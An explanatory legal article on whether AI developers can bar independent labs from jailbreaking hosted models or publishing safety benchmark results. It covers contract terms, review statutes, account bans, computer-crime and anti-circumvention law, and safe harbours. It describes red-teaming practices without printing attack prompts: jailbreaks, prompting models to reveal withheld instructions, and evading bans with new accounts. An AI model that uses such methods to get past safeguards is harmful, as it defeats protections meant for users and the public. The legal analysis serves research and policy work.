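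### California's narrower law

California already had a similar law, section 1670.8 of its Civil Code, which took effect on 1 January 2015. Crowell & Moring's *I Can’t Say What?* calls it the "right to gripe" law. It applies to contracts for the sale or lease of consumer goods or services, and forbids terms that waive a consumer's right to make "any statement" about the seller, its staff or its products. Consumers, the attorney general and local prosecutors can all sue under it, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. The civil penalty is up to $2,500 for a first violation and up to $5,000 for each later one, with up to $10,000 more if the violation was wilful, intentional or reckless.

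The statute also makes it unlawful to threaten to enforce such a term or to "otherwise penalize" a consumer for a protected statement. If a developer closed a consumer's account because of a critical post, the consumer could argue that the closure was a penalty. The argument would be harder if the consumer had also broken a valid ban on jailbreaking, since the developer could give that as its reason for closing the account.

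Latham & Watkins' *Website Terms of Use May Risk Liability Under California Law* (2024) reports that the statute led to little litigation until groups of plaintiffs began bringing class actions over the terms of retailers' websites. AI developers that sell subscriptions to consumers have the same reason as those retailers to check their terms.

| Who accepted the terms | Federal Act | California statute |
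|---|---|---|
| A person with a paid account for household use | Protected | Protected |
| A researcher with a paid account in their own name, used for work | Probably protected | Probably not protected |
| A university | Not protected | Not protected |
| A testing company | Not protected | Not protected |

### Permission to publish on conditions

Some sellers have decided they gain more from answering benchmarks than from banning them. By January 2020, the terms of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, let it publish tests of a customer's products if the customer tested AWS, whatever the customer's own terms said. Small Datum's *Copyleft vs the DeWitt Clause* (2020) compared this term to open-source licences that require people who share modified software to pass on the same freedoms.

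Databricks, a data-analysis company, removed its ban in November 2021. Under its new "DeWitt Embrace Clause", a competitor that benchmarks Databricks can no longer use its own ban to stop Databricks from testing it and naming it in the results. Olsson and Xin, who announced the change for the company, argued that customers need open comparisons and that a poor result is an opportunity to improve. Databricks also had a commercial reason to welcome comparisons, since it had just published a record result on a standard test called TPC-DS, along with a much weaker one for its competitor Snowflake.

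Snowflake replied with its own result and, according to Small Datum (2021), explained that anyone could repeat the test by signing up and spending about $300. Buyers could then compare two public claims and check at least one of them. In *Eliminating the DeWitt Clause for Greater Transparency in Benchmarking*, the database company SingleStore announced that it was dropping its ban too.

#### AWS and replication

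The current AWS terms, dated 11 May 2026, let customers benchmark its services and disclose the results on two conditions. Customers must include all the information needed to replicate the test, and they must let AWS benchmark their own products. The second condition places very little burden on a university.

This permission is in the terms for all AWS services, so it covers Amazon's own AI models, such as Nova. Other restrictions still apply, including a ban on extracting model weights or other underlying components from AWS's AI services. For services in beta, AWS owns customers' observations about how they perform and treats them as confidential, so a lab with early access to a beta model can't publish the model's score under the general permission.

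AWS offers many models from other companies through a service called Bedrock, where users also accept the terms for each model they use. Anthropic's commercial terms and Usage Policy apply on AWS's separate Claude Platform service. AWS can permit a benchmark of its own service, but it can't waive another developer's rule against bypassing safeguards.

The replication condition is reasonable for speed tests but can create a problem for safety research. To let others repeat its work, a red team would have to publish prompts that make the model produce dangerous material. Labs that measure accuracy may also want to keep their questions private, because a developer could train its next model on them. Both would have to ask AWS to accept private disclosure instead.

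Microsoft's cloud terms address this risk for an Azure tool that looks for weaknesses in the software built into devices. Customers who want to publish the tool's findings must first verify them independently and follow coordinated disclosure, a practice in which the maker normally gets a chance to fix a fault before the public hears about it. The rule protects other companies' products rather than Microsoft's own, but an AI developer could use a similar one for jailbreaks.

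#### Google Cloud and Microsoft

*DeWitt Clause*, a post on Google's developer forum, says section 7 of Google Cloud's general service terms requires Google's written consent to publish benchmarks of Cloud Spanner, a database. That reading may be too strict, because one version of the section required consent only for tests on behalf of a large rival cloud provider. Other customers could publish if they included the details needed to replicate the tests and let Google run tests in return. As a general term, section 7 would ordinarily cover Google's hosted AI models too, so a lab would need to check the wording of the version it accepted.

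Microsoft's SQL Server licences banned users from publishing benchmark results without its approval. A term collected in Law Insider's *Common use of Microsoft Clause in Contracts* instead let users publish tests of Microsoft's .NET programming components on stated conditions, and in return let the company publish tests of their competing products. Olsson and Xin wrote in 2021 that Azure had also adopted a reciprocal clause.

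Under Microsoft's current Azure terms, the AI models that Azure sells itself are covered by Microsoft's general terms for online services, with some additions. Other companies' models in the Azure Machine Learning catalogue are covered by those companies' own licences. Azure's rules for "limited access" AI services restrict who may use those services and for what purposes, but don't mention benchmarks. A tester who wants some content filters changed must register and keep to the uses stated on the registration form, so the form should describe the testing accurately.

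### Weighing a testing ban against public policy

Even if no statute protects the tester, a court can refuse to enforce a term on grounds of public policy. Courts often apply section 178 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* (1981), an influential summary of general contract law. Under that section, as under Virginia's UCITA, a public policy against the term must clearly outweigh the interest in enforcing it.

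The Restatement lists three considerations in favour of enforcement: the parties' justified expectations, any forfeiture that would follow if a court refused to enforce the term, and any special public interest in enforcing it. The considerations against enforcement are the strength of the opposing policy, whether refusing to enforce the term would further that policy, how serious and deliberate any misconduct was, and how directly the misconduct relates to the term.

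#### The interest in enforcement

A developer can justifiably expect customers not to defeat its safeguards, especially if the terms clearly prohibit this. It has less justification for expecting them to keep test results private, because AI developers routinely publish such scores themselves. But a university with lawyers that knowingly accepted a benchmark ban will find it harder to argue that the developer's expectation is unjustified.

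Forfeiture matters little in either case. It usually concerns a party that would lose something it had already earned, such as a builder who can't collect payment for finished work. The lab has paid for every prompt and would not lose anything it had already earned.

The public has an interest in enforcing bans on bypassing safeguards, because they give a developer grounds to act against people who want help with weapons or fraud. A court could still take account of a particular lab's precautions, since the Restatement directs it to consider the circumstances. There is much less public interest in enforcing a ban on publishing a percentage score. A report that prints working jailbreaks is closer to bypassing safeguards than to publishing a score.

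#### The policy against enforcement

To defend publication, the tester can cite the federal Act and the California statute as evidence of a public policy against using standard contracts to suppress reviews. The developer would reply that legislators chose to protect individuals and consumers, and that a court shouldn't extend their choice to universities. That objection is serious, but the federal Act expressly leaves state-law causes of action and other federal law in place, and it doesn't declare bans that bind institutions valid.

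Courts have also refused to enforce some promises of secrecy. In *Lachman v. Sperry-Sun Well Surveying Co.* (1972), an oil producer hired a company to survey a well and required it to keep the results confidential. The survey indicated that the well ran under a neighbour's land, and the surveyor told the neighbour. The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that public policy prevented the producer from recovering damages for the disclosure. A safety lab could compare its report to the surveyor's warning, but the surveyor disclosed a wrong against a particular person, and a developer whose model gives harmful answers 3 per cent of the time may not be breaking any law.

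A public policy against bans on probing is harder to prove. The courts in *Bowers* and *Davidson* enforced bans on reverse engineering, though both cases dealt mainly with copyright. California's 2025 law on the most advanced AI models requires large developers to publish information about safety and protects employees who report serious risks. The law shows that the state wants these risks known, but it gives outsiders no right to test a model against its developer's wishes.

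If courts refused to enforce bans on publication, testers could release their results without fear of damages, which would directly help the public learn about defects. Refusing to enforce bans on probing would help less, because the host could still close the tester's account.

The two factors about misconduct usually favour neither side. They could decide the case if the developer knew of a dangerous fault, advertised the model as safe and used its terms to keep the fault secret. The ban would then be part of the deception, and a court would have good reason to treat *Lachman* as a close precedent.

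A court would probably enforce a ban on probing if the tester deliberately defeated safeguards. It would be less likely to enforce a ban on publication, particularly if the finding concerns physical danger and the report omits the details of any attack. An institution that relied on section 178 would still be taking a considerable risk, because no settled line of cases applies it to AI safety tests.

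### Why the First Amendment seldom helps

The First Amendment limits how the government may restrict speech, and an AI developer is a private company. A tester could argue that the government becomes involved when a court enforces the developer's terms. The Supreme Court accepted a version of that argument in *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991) but still ruled against the speaker.

Dan Cohen, who worked on a political campaign in Minnesota, gave reporters damaging records about an opposing candidate after they promised not to identify him. Two newspapers published his name, and he lost his job. The US Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not prevent him from seeking damages under Minnesota's law on broken promises, because that law applied to everyone and the newspapers had chosen to make the promise.

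A lab that accepts a benchmark ban has also restricted itself, at least formally. It can point out that the newspapers made a specific promise to one person, while the lab clicked through a standard form. That difference helps the lab more under unconscionability or public policy law, where a court can also consider the value of open discussion.

In *Network Associates*, the software company invoked its constitutional right to free speech. It argued that having to warn the attorney general before using restrictive language would be a prior restraint, meaning a restriction imposed before someone speaks. The judge rejected the argument.

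### Whether 3 per cent is a fair figure

If the university holds the account, the lab can't use either review statute to defend its published figure. The lab would have to rely mainly on the public-policy test, unless it had used a cloud service whose terms permitted publication. The developer's best reply would be the traditional argument that an unsupervised test is unfair to the product. That argument is in some ways stronger for hosted models than it was for databases.

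Many models give different answers when a user repeats the same prompt. Suppose the true rate of harmful answers is 3 per cent and each of the 20,000 answers varies independently. About 95 per cent of such tests would produce between 550 and 650 harmful answers, or 2.8 to 3.2 per cent. Chance alone would therefore not explain the lab's result.

The calculation covers only random variation in the answers. If the lab wrote 100 basic questions and made 200 slight variations of each, the answers would be less independent than answers to unrelated questions, and the range could be much wider. The rate also depends on how the lab chose its prompts and decided which answers were harmful. A rate of 3 per cent on prompts designed to draw out harmful answers doesn't mean that 3 per cent of ordinary conversations produce them.

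Results also depend on the test set-up. A lab that uses the programming interface may test the model without filters that the developer adds to its consumer chatbot. This is like benchmarking a badly tuned database. A headline about the chatbot would then be misleading even if the lab had counted every answer correctly.

Updates can also make test results harder to reproduce. After New York's inquiry, Network Associates adopted a notice warning that its products changed frequently and asking testers to check that they had the current version. A developer can change a hosted model without the customer installing anything, and may withdraw the old version. Other researchers might then be unable to repeat the test, even if the lab had published its prompts and settings in full.

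These are good reasons for the lab to state the test dates, the model version, the settings, the source of the prompts and the margin of error, but weaker reasons to give the developer a veto. The developer can run the same prompts on its current model and publish the new rate, much as Snowflake responded to Databricks. If the lab needed consent, the developer could delay its answer until it had updated the model, then refuse because the result was out of date.

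## What a developer can do about a breach

Suppose the university lab has broken a valid term, either by sending jailbreaks or by publishing its 3 per cent figure without consent. The developer can close the lab's account at once without going to court. To get damages or an order against the lab, it needs a judge or an arbitrator, and it will struggle to show much loss if the lab paid its bill and reported accurate results. The lab would face a far larger claim if its conduct also infringed copyright or broke a federal computer law.

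### Suspension needs no lawsuit

For a tester, the most important difference between boxed software and a hosted model is who has to sue. The seller of boxed software couldn't take back a copy. World Programming kept its twelve copies of the SAS Learning Edition on its own machines, and SAS had to sue to do anything about them. A developer that hosts its model can cut off a tester's access, and a tester who objects has to bring the lawsuit.

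Breaches are also easier to detect with a hosted model than with licensed software. Network Associates apparently learned that a magazine wanted to review its firewall because the magazine asked. The host of a model receives every prompt, and many hosts run filters over both prompts and answers. A lab that sends thousands of similar requests, many of which the model refuses, stands out. Henderson and Lemley note that this monitoring reduces users' privacy, since it can mean examining confidential material.

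An account ban can distort an experiment's results as well as stop it. Suppose the developer closes the account after 8,000 of the 20,000 prompts, when the lab has counted 240 harmful answers. The rate is still 3 per cent, but the margin of error widens from 2.8–3.2 per cent to about 2.6–3.4 per cent. The ban does more damage if the lab sends its prompts subject by subject and the questions about weapons trigger it, because the lab then learns nothing about the remaining subjects. The lab can avoid this by shuffling the prompts beforehand.

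The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) describes two cases. Researchers who tested jailbreaks on several chatbots left Baidu's Ernie out of their main study because repeated failed attempts led to account suspensions. Midjourney banned a researcher who had reported that its image generator reproduced copyrighted images, then banned two more accounts he opened to finish the project. The Office also found many jailbreak studies of OpenAI's and Google's models that reported no suspensions or bans.

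Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) write in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that companies have suspended researchers without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. They add that a ban over one study can halt a researcher's other work on the same model, and that some researchers may choose milder attacks to avoid trouble. These observations come from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, so they don't establish how common these problems are.

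#### Appeals and legal limits

OpenAI's consumer terms let users appeal to the company's support team if they think a ban was a mistake. An appeal could help a tester whose work was wrongly flagged as criminal. It is less likely to help a tester who did bypass a safeguard, because the company can accept that the research was genuine and still uphold the ban because the tester broke the terms.

American law places few limits on a developer's power to ban a user. Developers' terms usually give them an express right to close accounts, and the duty of good faith that courts read into contracts seldom overrides an express right. A banned lab could ask for its unspent credit, but it would struggle to regain access. California's rule against penalising consumers for their reviews doesn't protect a university.

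Some online services have a further defence in section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects them when they act as publishers of other people's material. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs Meta In Publisher's Appeal Over Account Ban*, the Ninth Circuit relied on section 230 to reject a Canadian news site's claim that Meta broke their agreement by cancelling its Facebook account. An AI developer would find this defence harder to use against a safety lab, because the lab sends private questions to a model and doesn't ask the developer to publish anything.

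The European Union's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to give reasons when they suspend an account over content that breaks their terms. It is unclear whether a chatbot counts as a hosting service. Even if it does, an explanation doesn't guarantee that the tester gets the account back.

### The loss from a $400 test

Contract damages aim to put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept its promise. Suppose the lab paid $400 for its 20,000 prompts, or two cents each, and 500 of them were jailbreaks that broke the terms. If the lab had kept its promise, it wouldn't have sent those 500, and the developer would have received $10 less. Even if generating those answers cost the developer $15, it lost only $5.

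The developer would therefore look for other losses. For example, it might have spent $300 in staff time on a two-hour investigation and lost $20,000 in profit when a customer who read the report cancelled a contract.

| Possible loss | Amount | Can the developer recover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Price of 20,000 answers | $400 | No, the lab has paid |
| Shortfall on 500 jailbreaks | $5 | In principle |
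| Staff time | $300 | Perhaps |
| Profit from the lost customer | $20,000 | Unlikely under a ban on jailbreaks; arguable under a ban on publication |

The lab would dispute the $300, arguing that the developer would have paid its account monitors the same wages anyway. The developer might instead claim a fee for the permission the lab never sought. That claim would be more convincing if the developer already sold testing rights at a known price. If the developer proves a breach but no loss, a court may award a token sum such as a dollar.

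Whether the developer can recover the $20,000 depends on which promise the lab broke. The customer left because of the report and would have stayed if the lab had sent the same 500 jailbreaks but kept the results to itself, so the breach of the jailbreak ban is a poor explanation for the loss. If the terms forbid publishing benchmarks, publication is itself the breach and is much more closely connected to the loss. The developer would still have to prove that this customer left because of this report, and that the contract doesn't exclude lost profits, as many business agreements do.

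#### Harm to reputation from true findings

A company that wants compensation for damage to its reputation normally sues for defamation and has to prove that the statement was false. If the company is a public figure, the First Amendment also requires it to prove "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A developer can't meet either requirement if the lab's figure is accurate.

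Some companies have tried to avoid these requirements by suing for breach of contract. In *Compuware v. Moody's* (2007), a software company had paid a credit-rating agency to rate it and sued when the agency lowered the rating. The Sixth Circuit applied the actual-malice requirement to the contract claim as well, because the company was complaining about the effects of a published opinion.

The developer's best answer is *Cohen v. Cowles Media*, in which the Supreme Court let a source seek damages from newspapers that had promised not to name him. But the Court noted that Cohen sought compensation for losing his job, not for injury to his reputation. A developer could likewise present a lost customer as a specific financial loss caused by a broken promise of silence. That argument has some force against a lab that accepted a benchmark ban, but very little against one that promised only not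 to use jailbreaks.

#### Court orders

A court will usually order someone to stop breaching a contract only if money would not repair the harm, and it also considers the public interest. The developer could probably get an order against further jailbreaks more easily than one against publication. It would seldom need an order against jailbreaks, since it can close the account, but one might be useful against a tester who keeps returning under new names.

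American judges are very reluctant to forbid speech in advance, though less so when a lab has promised not to publish. Once the report is out, an order against publication does the developer little good. It would bind the lab and people acting with it, but not a newspaper that had independently reported the 3 per cent figure.

#### Fixed sums and arbitration

A developer could set the amount of damages in its terms. The social network X did this in 2024, setting damages of $15,000 for every million posts that someone views in a day beyond its limit. Courts enforce such sums if they are a reasonable estimate of the likely loss, and otherwise reject them as penalties. California is stricter in consumer contracts, where the seller generally has to show that the loss would be impracticable or extremely difficult to calculate.

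A charge of $10,000 for every unapproved benchmark would look like a penalty compared with the few hundred dollars of harm that the developer can prove. The developer would reply that harm from publication is hard to measure, which is the usual reason for agreeing a sum in advance, but it would still need to explain how it reached $10,000. For a researcher with a personal account, the Consumer Review Fairness Act probably voids the charge, because it also covers penalties for reviews.

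Under OpenAI's terms, an arbitrator would decide most of these questions. An arbitrator can usually award the same damages as a court, but courts will rarely correct an arbitrator's legal mistakes. The tester may also lose a procedural protection. California's anti-SLAPP law lets defendants ask a judge to strike out weak claims over speech on public issues at an early stage, and a California appeal court has held that it doesn't apply to claims in arbitration. (SLAPP stands for "strategic lawsuit against public participation".)

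### X's suit against a research group

The closest litigated case to a developer suing a safety tester is *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate* (2024). The center (CCDH), a non-profit, published reports that X was failing to act on hate speech and in some cases boosting it. X sued in 2023, saying the reports had driven away advertisers. It alleged that CCDH broke X's terms by collecting posts with automated tools, and that CCDH used another organisation's login to reach X's data at Brandwatch, an analytics company. X relied on the alleged login use for a claim under the federal computer-crime statute and for claims that CCDH interfered with Brandwatch's contracts.

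Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the whole case in March 2024, writing that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech." He relied on the anti-SLAPP law for the state-law claims and, as Fortune (2024) reported, did not let X amend its complaint.

Breyer's main reason was the kind of loss that X claimed. The Los Angeles Times' *Judge dismisses Elon Musk’s lawsuit against anti-hate watchdog on free-speech grounds* (2024) quotes his finding that X wanted damages for harm to its reputation while avoiding the burdens of a defamation claim. X had also spent money responding to the data collection. Engadget's *Judge dismisses X's lawsuit against anti-hate group* quotes his conclusion that X's worry about its image, rather than harm from the collection itself, had prompted any such spending.

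X's lawyer said the case was about protecting users' privacy. According to Courthouse News, Breyer found it impossible to read the complaint without concluding that X cared far more about CCDH's speech than about how it collected data.

X appealed to the Ninth Circuit. In their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2024) supporting CCDH, the ACLU, EFF and Knight First Amendment Institute go further than Breyer did. They argue that even if X could prove a recoverable loss, public policy should prevent it from enforcing its ban on data collection against research in the public interest. They treat the collection as part of the speech it makes possible. If the Ninth Circuit accepted that reasoning, safety testers could make a similar argument about their prompts.

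Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* describes a hearing at which the judges appeared sceptical of X. One questioned X's claim for contract damages, and another doubted that the defendants could be liable for publishing true information. The court had apparently not ruled by early December 2026.

The university lab could use Breyer's reasoning against a claim that the developer lost a customer because of the lab's jailbreaks. But his reasoning fits a benchmark ban less well, because X's terms restricted how people collected posts and didn't forbid them to publish what they found. A developer with a benchmark ban could also argue that the lab gave up its right to speak. The California Supreme Court wrote in *Navellier v. Sletten* (2002) that someone who validly contracts not to speak has in effect waived the anti-SLAPP law's protection if they later break that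 contract. The developer's argument would therefore depend on whether the ban was valid.

The other difference is that a developer might suffer real technical harm. Part of X's suit against Bright Data survived once X alleged a heavy burden on its servers. A lab that evaded its quota and slowed the service for other customers would be in a much worse position than one that paid $400 for ordinary use.

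### When a broken promise infringes copyright

In *MDY v. Blizzard*, a case about a World of Warcraft bot, the Ninth Circuit divided licence terms into conditions, which limit the scope of the licence, and covenants, which are only promises. Even breaking a condition infringes copyright only if the user does something that copyright reserves to the owner.

A developer therefore gains little by writing that its permission to use a hosted model is "conditional" on obeying the usage policy, because sending a forbidden prompt doesn't copy or adapt the model. The wording matters more in an open-weight licence. If the licence lets people copy the weights only on condition that they leave the safeguards in place, a researcher who removes the safeguards has both exceeded the licence and altered the work. The developer would then have an infringement claim, if copyright protects weights at all.

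### Computer-crime law after *Van Buren*

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) makes it a federal crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access, and it lets some victims sue. For years, many courts held that using a system for a purpose its owner had forbidden exceeded authorised access, which meant that breaking a website's terms could be a crime.

The Supreme Court rejected this reading in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant in Georgia had looked up a licence plate in a police database for money. He broke his department's rules, but he was entitled to use the database, so the Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access. The statute covers people who enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them. The Court did not decide whether a contract can put an area off limits or only a technical barrier can.

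A federal judge in Washington had already reached a similar result for researchers. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), academics planned to test job websites for discrimination by creating fake profiles, which the sites' terms prohibited. They feared prosecution under the CFAA and challenged it on First Amendment grounds. The judge held that breaking a consumer website's terms was not in itself a crime under the act, and dismissed the case because the researchers' plans didn't violate the act.

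The Ninth Circuit applied *Van Buren* in *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022). hiQ collected public LinkedIn profiles and kept doing so after LinkedIn told it to stop. The court concluded that the ban on access "without authorization" probably doesn't apply to pages that anyone can view. But the trial judge later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment against it. A company whose computer-crime claim fails can therefore still win a contract claim over the same conduct.

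#### Whether a jailbreak is hacking

A lab with a valid account is allowed to send prompts, so under *Van Buren* its purpose in sending them shouldn't matter. Some scholars think that getting past a trained refusal could count as entering a forbidden area. Henderson and Lemley call this a stretch, because the user has broken no code and stolen no password. Their view seems right for most red teaming, since a jailbreak often just rephrases a question that the model declined to answer. The developer has a better argument if the prompts extract hidden instructions, which are specific information on its computers that it never meant users to obtain.

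A tester who comes back after a ban takes a greater risk. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), Power Ventures kept collecting data from Facebook accounts, with the users' permission, after Facebook had told it in writing to stop and blocked its internet address. The Ninth Circuit held that this later access was without authorisation. A researcher who borrows a colleague's account after receiving a similar notice could face the same claim, even if the earlier jailbreaks were only a breach of contract.

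To sue under the CFAA, a company usually has to show at least $5,000 of loss within a year, and the developer's $300 of staff time is well below that. Since *Van Buren*, courts have also generally looked for technological harm, such as damaged files or the cost of repairing a system.

#### The Justice Department's policy

In 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the CFAA. Longpre and colleagues quote the department's definition of this research, which covers access solely to test, investigate or correct a "security flaw or vulnerability". The work must be done in a way designed to avoid harm, and mainly to promote security or safety.

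A test for stolen data or hidden instructions fits that definition fairly well. A test for racist answers or bad medical advice is harder to fit, because a secure model can still give them. Longpre and colleagues had to extend the definition to cover such tests. The policy also guides only federal prosecutors, so it doesn't prevent a state prosecution, a civil suit or an account ban.

### Anti-circumvention law and the 2024 decision

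Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work, and it bans tools made for that purpose. Glider's maker lost under the ban on tools because Glider evaded Warden, Blizzard's program for detecting and blocking bots. The Ninth Circuit held that Blizzard didn't have to show copyright infringement.

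A successful claim could be expensive. The statute allows damages of between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention. If each of the lab's 500 jailbreaks counted separately, it would owe at least $100,000, compared with the few hundred dollars available for breach of contract. (A court must waive damages if a non-profit educational institution proves that it had no reason to think it was breaking the law.)

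#### Why the Copyright Office refused an exemption

Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can adopt temporary exemptions to the ban on circumvention, on the Copyright Office's recommendation. In the review that ended in October 2024, the Hacking Policy Council and a group of academics sought one for good-faith research into the trustworthiness of AI, including bias. The Justice Department supported an exemption.

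The U.S. Copyright Office called the research valuable but recommended refusal, mainly because it thought that the research was unlikely to break section 1201 in the first place. It considered the barriers that researchers had described:

- **Accounts.** A password controls access, and hacking past it could break the law. A banned researcher who opens a new account enters a valid password, which may breach the terms but doesn't circumvent the lock.
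- **Rate limits.** These require users to hold back, not to supply a key. A researcher who adds delays between requests is complying with the limit.
- **Guardrails.** Developers filter prompts and answers, add hidden instructions and train models to refuse. None of this requires a user to enter information to gain access, and an almost unlimited variety of prompts gets through. The system processes a jailbreak like any other prompt.

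The Office also found no example of a researcher who had abandoned a project because of section 1201. Baidu had limited one study by suspending accounts, but an exemption would not have prevented that. The Office worried that an exemption might imply that similar research it didn't cover was illegal. An official told IPWatchdog that the refusal was not a judgement on the policy behind the research (*Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*, 2024).

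The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency that advises on these reviews, agreed about accounts and rate limits. It disagreed about one kind of jailbreak, taking the view that a researcher circumvents an access control by prompting a model to reveal instructions it was trained to withhold. It also gave more weight to researchers' statements that fear of section 1201 had discouraged them.

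#### What testers can take from the refusal

The decision helps testers more than a refusal normally would, because they can cite the Office's reasons in their defence. A court doesn't have to follow those reasons, however, and developers can cite *MDY* in reply. Warden scanned players' computers for bots rather than asking for a key, and the Ninth Circuit treated passing that scan as the process that gave access. A developer could say that a filter which inspects each prompt before the model receives it works in much the same way. The tester's best answer is that Warden kept a bot user out of the game, while a filter rejects one prompt and leaves the user free to send another.

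A lab that releases an automated jailbreaking program would need to win this argument, because the exemptions granted every three years cover only acts of circumvention. Even a successful petition would not have protected the lab from the ban on circumvention tools.

The current exemptions last until October 2027. The Office opened its last review in June 2023, about 16 months before the decision, so on the same timetable the next one would have begun in mid-2026. Supporters of AI research can apply again with new evidence, but they would need to find someone who gave up a study because of section 1201 itself rather than a likely ban.

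### Lawsuits against rivals and threats against testers

Henderson and Lemley found in 2025 that no model developer had sought damages or a court order to enforce its terms. That finding now needs some qualification. OpenEvidence sued competitors over its medical chatbot, and the suits included contract claims, but they settled. xAI also sued Ashley St. Clair, though not over how she had used Grok.

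In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group that it accused of using stolen customer credentials and software designed to bypass safeguards to access OpenAI's image generator on Azure. Its claims included violations of the CFAA and section 1201. The stolen credentials make this a much easier computer-crime case than one against a lab with its own paid account, but the section 1201 claim shows that a company might use that law against people who bypass AI safeguards.

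Distillation has so far led to more accusations than lawsuits. Henderson and Lemley report that after OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, a member of the Federal Trade Commission called DeepSeek's conduct unfair competition. OpenAI does not appear to have sued. Testers would learn little from such a suit, because the developer could claim sales lost to a rival product.

No developer appears to have sued anyone for testing a model's safety, but Henderson and Lemley say they have personally seen AI companies threaten to enforce their terms. They also say some companies have threatened researchers who published unwelcome results, accusing them of distilling the companies' models. A researcher may give in even with a strong defence, because a lawsuit is costly and the developer can easily close the researcher's account.

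Developers have a reason of their own to threaten a lawsuit without filing one. Many trained their models on material from websites whose terms prohibited automated collection, and they now face lawsuits over it. If a developer persuaded a court to enforce mass-market terms strictly against a university, those websites could cite the ruling against the developer.

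## Testing by permission

Testers can avoid much of this legal risk by getting the developer's permission. A developer may offer a safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue or ban researchers who follow stated rules. It may also pay outsiders for the faults they find, or let a chosen group work inside the company. In the European Union, a regulator can test the most powerful models without the developer's consent. These arrangements differ in who chooses the testers, what they may test, who controls publication, and what happens if the developer objects.

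### Two promises to researchers

In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues asked AI developers to make two voluntary promises to good-faith researchers. The first is a legal safe harbour, under which the developer would not sue or threaten to sue, and would waive any terms that forbid the research. It would also treat the research as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and bring no claim under section 1201 for bypassing technical protections. If someone else sued the researcher, the developer would make it known that the researcher had acted in good faith.

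The second is a technical safe harbour, under which the developer would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts. It would run an open appeals process, restore the accounts of researchers it had wrongly penalised, and not restrict research merely because the results might hurt the company. The university lab would need both promises. With only the first, it would not have to fear a lawsuit, but the developer could still close the lab's account after 8,000 of the 20,000 prompts.

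Both promises would cover tests for any behaviour that the usage policy prohibits, such as racist answers or bad medical advice, as well as searches for security flaws.

In return, researchers would test only the systems that the developer had listed, avoid disrupting them, and report flaws promptly. A researcher who came across other people's data would have to stop, report it and delete every copy. Researchers would keep the details of a flaw confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The lab could argue that a rate of 3 per cent includes no such details and publish it at once, but it couldn't publish its 500 jailbreaks until the period ended.

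Longpre and colleagues answer that the protection depends on what people do, so criminals could not gain it by calling themselves researchers. Someone who extracted instructions for a weapon and told nobody would have broken the rules, and could not justify this in court afterwards.

This is a good answer for the legal promise, because a court considers the evidence after the event, but it is less convincing for the technical promise, because a developer has to decide within hours or minutes whether to cut off an account that is requesting dangerous material. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and suggest two solutions. Universities or non-profits could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse of their access keys, as the University of Michigan has acted as an intermediary for research on Meta's user data. Alternatively, an independent body could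 review suspensions. A developer could still weaken the first solution by accepting only a few partners, and the second would come too late for a lab whose experiment had already stopped.

The value of a safe harbour also depends on who decides whether a researcher acted in good faith. In 2024, Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" over that decision in their existing policies for security researchers. Longpre and colleagues considered removing this discretion most important, and they were right, because a developer is least likely to see good faith in the research that embarrasses it most. OpenAI widened its safe harbour to cover "academic model safety research" after reading an early draft of their proposal, though the exact scope remained unclear.

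Even a generous promise binds only the company that makes it. A prosecutor could still bring charges, because some images are illegal to generate even for a test. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) therefore made their case to the US government. They pointed out that Congress had encouraged companies to protect security research but had not done the same for AI safety research.

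### HackerOne's standard wording

Several of the same researchers joined a larger group that published *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* in March 2025. The group proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, broad disclosure programmes, template legal language for safe harbours, and a way to pass reports between companies. A jailbreak that works on one model often works on others, so a tester who tells only one developer may leave the rest exposed.

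HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounty programmes for other organisations, released its own standard text on 20 January 2026. HackerOne (2026) presented it as a companion to its 2022 safe harbour for ordinary security research. CyberScoop reported that the text also builds on the Justice Department's policy against charging good-faith security researchers.

An organisation that adopts HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* declares that good-faith AI research is authorised. It then makes three promises:

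- It exempts the research, "on a limited basis", from any term of service or usage policy that would interfere with it.
- It will not sue researchers or report them, including for bypassing technological protections.
- If someone else sues, it will make known on request that the research was in good faith, as far as it has the information.

The exemption would free the lab from the bans on reverse engineering and bypassing safeguards. Its effect on a benchmark ban is less clear, because HackerOne defines the research as testing, evaluating, investigating or correcting a problem, and doesn't mention publishing the results. The lab could argue that evaluation is of little use if nobody learns the outcome. A developer could reply that it waived its limits on testing but not on disclosure.

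The definition covers any "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome", which is wider than the Justice Department's definition and includes harmful answers. The researcher must try to avoid harm and use the findings mainly to promote safety. The protection applies only to research that the tester reports to the organisation while the programme is active, so a lab that went straight to a newspaper would not be protected.

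HackerOne lists conduct that may not count as good faith, including withholding findings until someone pays for them and taking sensitive data. Another example is reverse engineering, training or otherwise duplicating an AI system "to create a competing product or service". World Programming, which studied SAS's software to build a rival, would therefore get no protection. A lab that trained a small model to score answers should be safe, because the model doesn't compete with anything the developer sells. But a university that also develops its own chatbot would be wise to ask first, as HackerOne recommends in doubtful cases.

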